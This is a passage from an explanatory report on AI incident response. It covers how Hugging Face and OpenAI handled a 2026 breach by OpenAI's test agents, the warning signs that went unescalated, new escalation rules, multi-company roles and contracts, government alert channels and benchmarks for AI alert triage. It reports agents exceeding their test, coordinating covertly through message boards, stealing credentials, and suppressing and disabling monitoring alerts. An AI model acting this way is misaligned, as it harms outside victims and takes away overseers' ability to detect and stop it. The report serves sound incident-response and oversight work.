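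### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face's first warning came from software that uses a language model to separate real security signals from daily noise. A correlation between several of these signals revealed the intrusion.

The company closed the weaknesses the agents had used to get in, removed the agents from the affected systems and rebuilt the compromised nodes (the machines in a computing cluster). It revoked and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. It also checked that its software packages were clean, hired outside forensic specialists and told the police. Because it could not yet rule out harm to customers, it advised all users to replace their access tokens.

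Responders who rebuild a machine instead of cleaning it don't have to find everything the intruder left behind. But a rebuilt machine offers little protection if the intruder still has a working password. According to OpenAI's report, the agents had collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code and internal messaging, so it was sensible to replace more credentials than the evidence strictly required.

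OpenAI's call on 20 July was a small outside check on this work. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and wanted the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had replaced two of them before anyone told it where the stolen copies were. Neither company says how many credentials were in the files, so this doesn't show that Hugging Face had replaced them all.

Hugging Face then had to find out what the agents had done. Its log contained more than 17,000 events, and its later reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups. At one minute per action, a person would need about 37 eight-hour days to read them. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze the log. They rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company says the analysis took hours instead of days.

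Hugging Face first tried to do the analysis by sending large numbers of real attack commands to commercial AI models hosted by other companies, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. A filter that has only the text of a request may be unable to distinguish a responder asking what a malicious command does from an attacker asking for help with one. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

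The agents that attacked Hugging Face had run with reduced safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability, so Hugging Face was working under restrictions that the agents didn't have. Hugging Face doesn't name the providers that blocked it, so it is unclear whether OpenAI was one of them. It says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted security teams fuller access to its models. That could help in a future incident, but a company that applies during one may not get access in time.

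Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, and it doesn't report how often the AI analysis was wrong. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on AI to read the agents' transcripts, and they describe their AI helpers as "often-unreliable". Responders can't use even a reliable model if its safeguards block the work.

Despite its strengths, the response came too late to prevent serious damage. In less than 13 hours, mostly over Saturday night, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access to several clusters. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. To stop the agents from spreading, Hugging Face would have had to detect them on the first day and act that night.

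It is uncertain how much Hugging Face's containment shortened the attack. OpenAI credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity. But Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons they couldn't determine, and that traffic on the message board had fallen sharply by the end of the 13th, so some of the agents may have stopped running before anyone removed them.

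### The warnings that OpenAI did not escalate

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident. One internal team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the July incident didn't know the board existed or why communication between agents mattered.

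According to the technical report, at least some incident response staff, and not only researchers, knew about the message board. On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test in which agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call response staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Eight days later, their leaders opened a security incident without knowing about the board.

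The decision of 27 June is easier to understand given that OpenAI had told these agents to hack. An agent that scans a network during a hacking test looks much like one doing its job, so an on-call engineer who could explain the alert might reasonably consider the matter closed. But the instruction to hack didn't explain why agents that should have been isolated were communicating with one another, or why their activity had reached a shared server outside the test.

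By ordinary security standards, much of the work on 5 and 6 July was good. The agents' activity had crashed the server, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They also blocked the known weakness, rebuilt the server and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software.

The rebuild also cleared the message board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect. Willison's earlier timeline, based on the Black Hat talk, instead lists deleting the messages among the steps OpenAI took. Either way, the most visible sign of the agents' behaviour disappeared before the people in charge understood it. OpenAI had kept the old server's storage, so the notes may well have survived, but preserving evidence helps only if someone reads it knowing what to look for.

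The repair fixed a flaw in the server but left other causes in place. The agents that built the second board came from a model that had been in training while the first board was available, so they may already have learned to look for such channels. OpenAI's models had also never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, it gave persistent agents the same sort of task on a server with that one flaw fixed.

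On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, which was some early evidence that the repair had worked. About 35 hours later, another attempt succeeded. Three failed attempts were weak evidence that the repair would hold if thousands of agents kept trying.

Response was difficult partly because the behaviour had no obvious category. OpenAI says that agents' actions don't always fit its existing safety or security categories, and that recognising them can take several specialist teams. A separate case supports this. In September, after a press report about the wiki that OpenAI's agents had made, the company explained that it had regarded the episode as misalignment, meaning behaviour the developer didn't intend. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying that the wiki seemed similar to examples it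 had already published. A finding treated as research may be studied carefully and described in a blog post, but it doesn't prompt an urgent call to stop the run.

Outside readings of the technical report are harsher than OpenAI's own. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The record supports both claims. People noticed the problem in late May and on 27 June, so better detection alone would not have been enough. OpenAI also needed a rule requiring someone with the authority to stop the tests to make a decision when people noticed such a problem.

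### What the two responses can and cannot establish

Skill alone doesn't explain why Hugging Face's delay was shorter than OpenAI's, because the two companies had different problems. Hardly anyone should be running strange commands on Hugging Face's production servers, so unusual activity there is strong evidence of an attack. OpenAI was looking for unauthorised hacking in an environment full of authorised hacking. Its tests in July launched tens of thousands of agents, and Wijk and colleagues found about 1,200 on the main message board. Still, OpenAI designed the tests and should have expected this difficulty.

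The case shows that two companies can investigate the same incident, and even discuss it, without realising it is the same one. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe, and nobody had reason to compare evidence. The companies made the connection three days later, when OpenAI supplied specific credentials and Hugging Face recognised them. Hugging Face also reported that its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's server and an outside account the agents had used for storage.

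Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July contained no addresses, account names or other identifiers that readers could search for in their logs. Leaving them out was defensible so early, because some might have pointed to innocent parties. But if such details had led OpenAI to recognise its server's name on the 17th, it could have stopped the tests two days before the agents took over one of its research clusters. Publishing them would still have been too late to protect Hugging Face.

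One case can't show how often warnings like those of May and June matter. OpenAI's staff presumably see agents do many odd things, and the few that lead to serious problems stand out only in hindsight. It is also not certain that escalation would have prevented the break-in. Leaders who knew about the message board might still have blocked it and resumed testing, particularly if they believed the rebuilt server was secure.

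The case also doesn't show which missing safeguard mattered most. OpenAI ran the tests without the filters and instructions it uses in its products, without its usual monitoring of agents' reasoning, and on a server with undiscovered flaws. Correcting any one of these might have changed the outcome. The account of the response comes almost entirely from the companies, because the METR and Redwood study didn't cover OpenAI's investigation or planned repairs.

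### The changes OpenAI announced

On 20 July responders disabled 311 parts of the server that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and blocked the hacking test. Containing the model took longer. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used the main model's family, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version. To withdraw a model completely, a company needs to know where every copy is running.

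OpenAI's August reports describe further changes, some already in force and others still in development.

| Area | In place by 26 August, according to OpenAI | Still in development |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A requirement to monitor the written reasoning of its most capable models during training and tests that involve tools | Coverage of every workload in which a model has tools |
| Escalation | Automatic alerts to researchers and security engineers, day and night for the most severe cases | Written triggers for each level of severity, including unauthorised coordination between agents |
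| Authority to stop | Paged responders can end an experiment, and should pause it if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | Detailed rules on who isolates systems, tells affected parties and approves a restart |
| Means of stopping | Staff can stop individual runs | A company-wide tool for halting a whole type of test, and automatic shutdown if nobody responds |
| Isolation | Additional controls between risky tests and the internet | More isolated test environments |

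The 30-minute rule is probably the most important change, because uncertainty now leads to a pause. OpenAI also aims to send notices within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. If both limits had applied to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, the tests would have stopped by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

The rule might not have helped on 27 June. Responders had an explanation for that alert, and someone who expects hacking in a hacking test could dismiss it as a false positive well within half an hour. The triggers that OpenAI was still writing in August would deal with this better, because they would make unauthorised coordination between agents a reason to escalate, whatever the test was for.

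OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents often described their plans openly in their reasoning. But the company had used its knowledge of this incident to improve the monitors it applied to old records. If the deployed system benefited from the same knowledge, its success on this case is weaker evidence that it would catch a different one. An alert would also have helped only if it had been handled better than the one in June.

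Outsiders can confirm only a few of the changes. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September with six reports of cases from the previous six months, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misalignment. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that OpenAI was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems. The six reports are good evidence that disclosure has changed, but they can't show whether an engineer with a concern on a Saturday would now reach the right person.

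According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI deserves credit for finding and disclosing this. But most of the new escalation process begins with an alert, so an agent that can suppress the alert can prevent the 30-minute clock from starting. Monitoring therefore needs to run where agents can't reach it, and the run should stop if a monitor goes silent, as with the retailer's refund agent.

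### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack and other incidents. The state accuses the company of deceiving the public about its safeguards, and of testing models in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, despite knowing they were dangerous. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored clear evidence of agents escaping in the weeks before the break-in, so the missed signs of May and June are likely to matter in the case.

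Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct. The state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and repayment of money that people and organisations lost, according to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It cites its technical report, the independent study, its stronger safeguards and the new disclosure framework as evidence of openness.

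The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has tested these claims. Full details would help show how unusual the failures of May and June were. The Hugging Face incident was an exception to a process that usually works if staff noticed and stopped most of the 80 cases quickly. But if they found most of them by accident, or only by searching old records after July, OpenAI's escalation problem extended well beyond one message board.

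## Who does what when several organisations are involved?

OpenAI's leaders began their July response without knowing about a message board that their on-call staff had already seen. An organisation can make this less likely by agreeing beforehand who makes which decisions and whom they must tell. Companies have to settle those questions with each other by contract, but there may be no contract when an agent harms a stranger.

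### Roles inside one organisation

| Role | Work during the incident | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Incident commander | Keeps one list of facts, tasks and decisions, and calls in other people | What to do next, and when to escalate |
| Security staff | Look for an intruder, revoke credentials, preserve evidence | Whether to treat the event as an attack for now |
| Machine-learning engineers | Find the faulty component, replay failed requests, prepare a rollback | Which component to change |
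| Service owner | Explains what depends on the system and runs the fallback | How long to accept the cost of containment |
| Legal staff | Check contracts and reporting duties | What the organisation must tell an authority |
| Communications staff | Keep customers and the press informed | How to word public statements |

The commander should leave the debugging to others, because someone absorbed in reading logs soon loses track of everything else. Security staff and machine-learning engineers need to discuss the incident together, because each group tends to look for the explanation it knows. For example, if an agent opens files it has never used before, an intruder may be controlling it, or it may have misread its task.

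Somebody must also have the authority to switch the system off at any hour without anyone else's approval. This could be the commander or the service owner. If that person answers 80% of night calls, adding two equally reachable deputies cuts the chance that nobody answers from 20% to 0.8%, provided their absences are independent. Restarting should need more people than stopping, because a mistaken restart can repeat the incident, while a mistaken stop usually interrupts business for a few hours.

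The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives* explains why the usual approvals are too slow. It cites one security firm's finding that in 2025 criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached. In the fastest quarter of intrusions that another firm investigated, data theft took 72 minutes. The FBI advises organisations to settle in advance which protections act automatically, who can act without waiting, and which decisions stay with the person in charge of the service. It also suggests asking whoever can take the service offline when they would do it, since a manager who has never considered that question is unlikely to answer it well during an emergency.

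### Two models for a written policy

Four of Brennen's nine topics for an AI incident policy are questions about people. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan* covers most of the nine topics and is a template for public agencies, with blanks for names and job titles.

| Brennen's topic | What San José's template provides |
|---|---|
| Who takes part | A team lead and two analysts, with other departments as needed |
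| Who makes decisions | The lead declares an incident, and the team may take any steps it considers necessary to contain it |
| How to triage | Three levels of risk, with triggers for moving up |
| How to reproduce and verify an incident | No procedure, though it requires tests before a system returns to use |
| Whether to watch an attacker or cut access | Nothing |
| Chain of custody | A log of who handled each piece of evidence, when, and where they kept it, with signatures at each handover |
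| Communications | Procedures agreed beforehand with legal, public affairs and executive staff |
| Who is accountable | The lead, who coordinates investigations |
| Who revises the policy | A review at least "bi-annually", but no named reviewer |

The three levels are based mainly on harm to people. At the lowest level, such as when a normally accurate system occasionally gives a wrong recommendation, the team and the system's owner can handle the incident without a meeting. The middle level includes cases where a system sometimes stops a human from overriding it. The top level usually involves clear evidence of harm to someone's civil rights, healthcare or employment. Under the template, a team that is unsure whether harm has occurred should lean towards finding that it has.

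These arrangements suit a biased hiring tool discovered during working hours better than an agent that is deleting records at night. People report incidents by email, the lead convenes the more serious responses by sending a meeting invitation, and the top level's management team has eleven entries, including elected officials. The template also puts the instruction to pause affected systems in the eradication phase, next to the root-cause analysis. An agency that adopts it should move that instruction to the earlier containment phase, add telephone numbers to the team list, and name one person who can act before the meeting starts.

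People filling in the template state how long each containment measure should last, such as four hours for an emergency workaround or two weeks for a temporary one. This is worth copying almost anywhere, because an emergency workaround without an end date can easily become permanent.

Larger organisations will already have much of what they need. Hengesbaugh (2026), a data and cybersecurity lawyer, writes in *Preparing for AI incidents* that many organisations have tested crisis and cyber plans, but not many have updated them for AI. San José allows agencies to staff the team with their existing IT or cybersecurity employees.

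A ten-person shop can't copy all of this. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs, even without allowing for holidays. The shop can instead limit what its AI can do while nobody is watching. For example, the chatbot could answer questions overnight, while an agent that pays refunds would run only during working hours.

The shop's plan could fit on one sheet of paper that lists who may switch the AI off and how, who replaces that person, the supplier's emergency number, and where to find the records. It should be printed, since the incident may take down email. The engineer can both lead the response and make the repairs, as long as the owner deals with the customers and the lawyer.

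### One failure in three companies

Suppose the retailer had bought its refund agent from a provider that serves 200 shops, and that the agent runs on a model developed by a third company. At 18:00 the provider moves 150 of the shops to a new version of the model. The old version always checked that the warehouse had received a parcel before paying the refund, but the new one often skips this step. By 21:00 each of the 150 shops is losing about $1,000 an hour.

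The retailer's night clerk notices the problem first, because refunds have tripled and hardly any parcels have arrived. She blocks the agent's access to the retailer's payment account, which stops the losses for that one shop, but she can't see that the model has changed. When she phones the provider, an engineer there compares all 200 shops and finds the missing step only in those with the new version. Switching those shops back to the old version stops losses of nearly $150,000 an hour, far more than the clerk's own fix did.

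The developer has received ordinary requests and returned plausible answers all evening, so its monitoring may show nothing wrong. But the developer is best placed to find out why the new version skips the step, and it can warn its other customers.

| | What it can see | What it can stop | What it must ask the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Changes to the model, its training and tests, and requests to its servers if its privacy terms allow | An account, a version or the whole model, if it hosts the model | Which tools and documents the model was using, what harm followed, and what would break if the model went offline |
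| Provider | Its own instructions to the model, searches and tool calls, across many customers | A tool, a feature or every customer's agent | Whether the model changed (developer), and which actions were wrong (deployer) |
| Deployer | Complaints, payments, its own documents and the effects on people | The agent's access to its accounts and data | The logs, the model version and a way back to the earlier one |

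A deployer that runs an open-weight model itself takes on most of the provider's work, and may have no developer to phone.

Each company keeps its own commander because no company can give orders to another's staff. The company that can stop the most harm quickly should lead the joint containment, and in this case that is the provider. The other companies should not wait for the provider before using their own switches.

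The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* describes why cooperation between organisations often fails. It summarises a closed session in December 2025 with 36 experts from 12 countries, and its points had notable support but not consensus. Developers know how the model works and deployers see how it affects people, but confidentiality clauses typically keep each from seeing the other's data, so nobody can trace the failure.

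A company's role can also change. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on it takes on the provider's duties. According to The Future Society, companies further down the chain often lack the technical knowledge to tell whether their changes have this effect. They should settle the question when they make the change, so that it is clear who the provider is before an incident occurs.

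### What the contract should say

The clerk's evening would have gone much worse if the provider's phone line had been closed until nine the next morning, or if the developer had already withdrawn the old version. A contract can deal with both problems.

| Term | What to ask for | Where it may run into trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Access to logs | The deployer's own prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and model versions, within an hour of asking | The provider has to separate them from other customers' data |
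| Notice of model changes | The date and version of each change in advance, and the option to delay it | An urgent safety fix may have to come before the notice |
| Round-the-clock contacts | A number on each side, answered by someone who can stop the agent | A support desk may only be able to open a ticket |
| Right to roll back | The earlier model, instructions and tool settings, available for perhaps 90 days | The developer may have withdrawn the old version because it was dangerous |
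| Preservation of evidence | An end to automatic deletion as soon as either side gives notice, and a record of every handover | Privacy law may require someone to delete or restrict some of the data |

The contract should also let both sides share evidence about an incident despite their usual confidentiality terms. It could protect either side from damages claims for stopping the agent briefly and in good faith. Otherwise, an engineer may delay stopping the agent until a lawyer has estimated the cost of the downtime.

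The provider needs matching terms from the developer. It can't honestly promise a retailer a 90-day rollback if the developer withdraws old versions after 30 days.

Most small shops cannot negotiate any of this, but they can compare suppliers' standard terms before buying and rely on controls that no supplier can take away, such as a daily limit on refunds set with the payment company.

### When the victim has no contract

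Contracts don't help people who have no agreement with the organisations involved. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted had none with UK AISI or Anthropic, but Hugging Face had OpenAI as a customer, which gave OpenAI a reason to call on 17 July.

In their October guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations that train or test agents to create a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents. The last three practices in the guidance are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

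That criticism is partly right. The guidance mentions victims, but it is voluntary and mainly for the organisations whose agents cause the trouble. A victim first has to work out whose agent it was. A channel for outside reports would help if someone on duty could search the company's records for the address or account name in the report, but much less if reports went to a general inbox.

### Channels for warning others

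Someone who doesn't know whose agent is attacking needs a channel that reaches many companies at once. J-AISI's proposed early-warning network would be one, but it doesn't exist yet.

CISA's AI cybersecurity playbook of January 2025 comes closest to a working arrangement. It uses the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership that CISA runs with companies and other agencies. The playbook has checklists of what to tell CISA: what happened, how someone noticed it, which AI components it affected, and technical clues such as network addresses. CISA can then combine reports from several companies, notify other likely victims, and share ways to detect and block the attack.

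In July, if Hugging Face had already found the name of OpenAI's server, CISA could have asked the large AI companies whether any of them recognised it. This could have shortened the four days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible.

The playbook is voluntary, and CISA can't order a private company to stop a model. The playbook relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from some lawsuits over the cyber threat information they share. Congress let that law lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025, so companies should check that the protection still applies before they need it.

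The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 is much narrower. It covers information about weaknesses in frontier models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for instance to improve threat detection or to prepare countermeasures for their response plans. The Forum argues that this focus gets useful details to the teams who can act on them.

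Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The update doesn't give the number of exchanges or how quickly any of them happened. A few months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had called it unclear how the information-sharing agreement was implemented and used, and it mostly still is.

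The agreement could help one member warn another about a new jailbreak within hours. It would have done little for Hugging Face, which isn't one of the six members. The July attack also may not fit the three categories well, because OpenAI's agents were attacking another company's servers, not a frontier model, although their behaviour revealed a capability of concern. The Forum plans to test sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and to build channels to governments as needed.

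The newest promise is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, a declaration by governments and AI companies. Its text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), calls rapid alert systems "essential" and says they should build on existing arrangements, including those for cybersecurity. Signatories would share timely information on serious cyber incidents, loss of control over AI, and warning signs of serious harm. But they commit only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and the text doesn't specify a contact point, alert format or deadline.

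The commitment on shutdowns is firmer. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The commitment would cover tests like OpenAI's, but not copies that other people have downloaded.

OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed the Paris Call. The US, China, Google and Meta did not, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Stanciuc also reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Sources disagree on the signatories, with Government.nl naming nine countries and nine companies and Stanciuc counting six countries and ten companies.

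| Channel | Who can use it | What it offers during a live incident | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCDC playbook | Any company willing to contact CISA | A body that can connect reports and warn other victims | Power to make a developer act |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six member companies | Confidential details of attacks and weaknesses | Most victims, and any published response time |
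| Paris Call | Its signatories | Nothing new yet | A contact point, an alert format and deadlines |

### What governments have built so far

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government called for federal capacity to respond when AI systems fail. Raunak and Cihon quote the plan's aim of building AI into "existing incident response doctrine" for the public and private sectors. The government told NIST to work with industry so that response teams' standards, methods and equipment would cover AI. The plan's example of equipment was the "fly-away kit", a portable set of tools that a team takes to an incident.

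NIST is addressing this question partly through two workstreams, one on attacks against AI and one on misuse and malfunction. Its May workshop included a panel on roles and responsibilities for AI agents, according to the agenda. The main direct result is a report on the workshop, which more than 400 people attended. In its November bulletin, NIST still listed the update of SP 800-61 and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work. The plan is only sixteen months old, and the workshop took place in its tenth month. Eighteen months would be a reasonable time to write an update.

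The second workstream has produced more if the October guidance counts towards it. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes that guidance as the federal government's most detailed on cybersecurity for AI test environments. The guidance also defines a new kind of event, the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures.

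This definition applies whether or not the agent had lawful authority, so it would probably cover the deletion of PocketOS's database. It can also cover harm outside computer security, such as an agent moving machinery or making payments without permission. One event can be both a control incident, where the AI system is the source, and a cybersecurity incident, where a system or its information is the target.

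A prompt injection doesn't count as a control incident, because the attacker instructed the agent. Like NIST's two earlier categories, the control incident category depends on a cause that responders may learn only late. The guidance calls for organisations to set their own severity scores and defers further work on scoring, so a company and a government agency could still disagree about how serious the same incident is.

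The Future Society recommends that governments legally require major developers and deployers to demonstrate, before releasing a high-risk system, that they can respond to incidents. It also wants governments to have emergency powers with explicit thresholds, named leaders and access to resources, since confusion about authority wastes time in a crisis. Some participants in its session objected that precautionary requirements are burdensome, speculative and politically hard to sustain.

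The case for emergency powers is strong where a developer can't or won't stop a dangerous model. But suddenly withdrawing a widely used model could also endanger people, as O'Brien and colleagues warned. Any such power should therefore have a time limit and a quick review, and an official should find out in advance which hospitals and emergency services depend on the model.

### A new AI response body or the existing teams

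One argument for a separate body is that cyber teams look for intruders, but many AI incidents involve no intruder, as In-Q-Tel's older sample showed. A cyber agency may know little about a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, or may not understand why it matters that AI agents have started leaving one another notes.

The Future Society identifies a second gap, which is that government AI safety institutes have much of the technical expertise but no enforcement powers, while regulators have the powers but often lack the expertise. A new body could combine the two. Giving the institutes enforcement powers instead might make companies less willing to let them test unreleased models, which companies currently do voluntarily.

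The best argument for extending existing teams is that an organisation reporting an incident doesn't know its cause. A hospital whose scheduling agent is cancelling operations at night can't tell whether it has a faulty model, a bad document or an intruder, so it shouldn't have to choose which of two teams to call. Existing teams also have duty rosters, legal arrangements and contacts at other organisations, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends building on them. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* that CISA is already preparing for serious cyber and infrastructure threats.

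A new body would also be expensive to staff around the clock. Keeping two people on duty at all times requires about ten staff, allowing for leave, which is a third of J-AISI's workforce in March 2026. If serious AI incidents are rare, those ten would spend most nights waiting and get little practice.

The July attack mostly supports extending existing teams. Hugging Face removed the agents with ordinary security work, but it had no quick way to find out whose they were. A national cyber team with a few AI specialists on call could have helped with that. OpenAI lacked someone who understood the message board and could stop the tests. Fixing that was OpenAI's responsibility, and no public body would have known about the problem unless someone had reported it.

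Cyber teams shouldn't be the only ones to get AI specialists. If most serious incidents turn out to involve bad medical advice or faulty payments, health and financial regulators will need them just as much. Lending an AI expert to CISA or any other agency would not give it the power to order a developer to stop a model, so legislators would have to decide who should have that power.

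## How much of the response can be handed to AI?

Even an organisation with people on duty all night may respond too slowly. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, and Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 events after its break-in. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, argues that analysts' attention limits a large security team more than computing power does. In Canale's experiments, a language model judged each alert in 0.9 to 6.1 seconds, at a cost of less than one cent. AWS, Microsoft and others already sell AI agents for handling incidents, according to *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a test of such agents.

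How much a wrong answer matters depends on the task.

| Task | What the AI does | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting alerts | Closes false alerts and passes on the rest | Nobody investigates a real attack |
| Reconstructing events | Builds a timeline from the logs | Responders overlook a stolen password or an affected customer |
| Finding the cause | Names the faulty part | Engineers repair the wrong thing while the harm continues |
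| Taking action | Disables, restarts or changes something | A healthy service stops, or data disappears |

When AI produces a timeline or a diagnosis, a person can check it before anyone acts on it. But people may never see an alert that the AI has closed, and they may learn of an automatic action only after it has finished.

### Sorting alerts

Published results on alert sorting range from excellent to alarming, depending partly on who gathers the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (March 2026), Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues found that GPT-5 correctly judged 98 of 100 network alerts in one set and 34 of 35 in another. GPT-5 was given a recording of the relevant network traffic with each alert.

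*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common designs of AI agent, which had to search for their own evidence. The test used 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a staged attack. All five agents used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and each dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

The agents often treated an empty search as proof of safety, even though they may have looked in the wrong place. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. Asking an agent to review its own decision led to more mistakes overall. One design corrected 16 mistakes this way but introduced 79.

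Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among three agents. One proposed a decision, a second challenged it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decided between them. The third required stronger evidence for closing an alert than for passing it on. With the same model, the share of missed attack alerts fell to 3.1%. People had to review 18.4% of all alerts, but little of that effort was wasted, since 18.0% of all alerts came from the attack.

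A newer model doesn't remove the problem by itself. In Canale's November 2026 tests on a simulated company network, Google's Gemini 4 closed about 90% of the false alerts, but it also left 12 of the 39 detected attacks with no open alert.

Canale then limited what the model could decide. Alerts with a high risk score went straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 could close the others only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. Canale also improved the detection system that produced the alerts. Over three simulated periods, false alerts fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, and the model missed none of the 25 attacks that depended on its decision. On three new periods, it missed 4 of 23. Across all six periods, it missed about 8%, compared with 31% before, although better detection contributed more to the overall result than the limits did.

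### Reconstructing events

Jajodia and colleagues also tested AI models on 25 investigations with 229 questions, such as which file an attacker had downloaded. The best model answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25. On evidence from computer memory, Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered about 87% of the questions correctly in easy cases and 33% in hard ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

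An incomplete timeline can still save days of reading if each entry cites a log record that a person can open. In Canale's tests, no model cited an event absent from its evidence, but only 56% to 68% of the events cited for real attacks belonged to the attack. Omissions are harder to catch because the timeline has no links to the missing records. A team can at least check whether the timeline includes the events the team already knows about.

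### Finding the cause

The best-known test is Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025), which contains 335 failures from three companies' software and over 68 gigabytes of records. Depending on the case, the AI must name the faulty component, the reason for the fault, the time it began, or some combination. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds 500 cases in which researchers also know how each fault spread. *ITBench-AA* (2026), which the testing company Artificial Analysis developed with IBM, tests whether agents can find the components responsible for failures in cloud software. Its leaderboard is on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page.

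| Test | Earlier best score | Newer result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | 11.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, January 2025 | 34.9%, Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 |
| ITBench-AA | Below 50%, May 2026 | 56.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol, late November 2026 |
| OpenRCA 2.0 | None | 20.7% on average for 11 leading models, June 2026 |

The Opus figure comes from LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page. In November, *DataTrace* (2026) still described strong models as solving well under half of OpenRCA's cases.

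Knowledge of the particular system seems to help AI diagnose faults a lot. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, wrote rules for recognising faults from past failures in one installation, then tested them on a second installation of the same software. With the rules, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.1% to 35.9%. They also describe an earlier system that scored 34% to 47% on OpenRCA's three datasets, but only 10% to 16% without its collection of troubleshooting knowledge. A company can write such rules from its own incident reviews.

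Models that score low on exact answers can still give useful partial ones. In OpenRCA 2.0, the models named at least one faulty service in 76.0% of cases, and an engineer with a short list of suspects can work much faster. But the models correctly traced how the fault led to the symptoms in only 61.5%, so some right answers may have been lucky. *JustDiag!* (2026) proposes that a diagnosis include its evidence, the explanations it rejected and any remaining doubt. This would help whoever approves a repair tell a finding from a guess.

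All of these scores concern ordinary software, so they are weak evidence of how well AI would find a bad document or a planted memory in an AI system. *LongRCA Bench* could help measure this, since it contains 1,140 failed runs by AI agents in which people marked the step that caused the failure.

### Taking action

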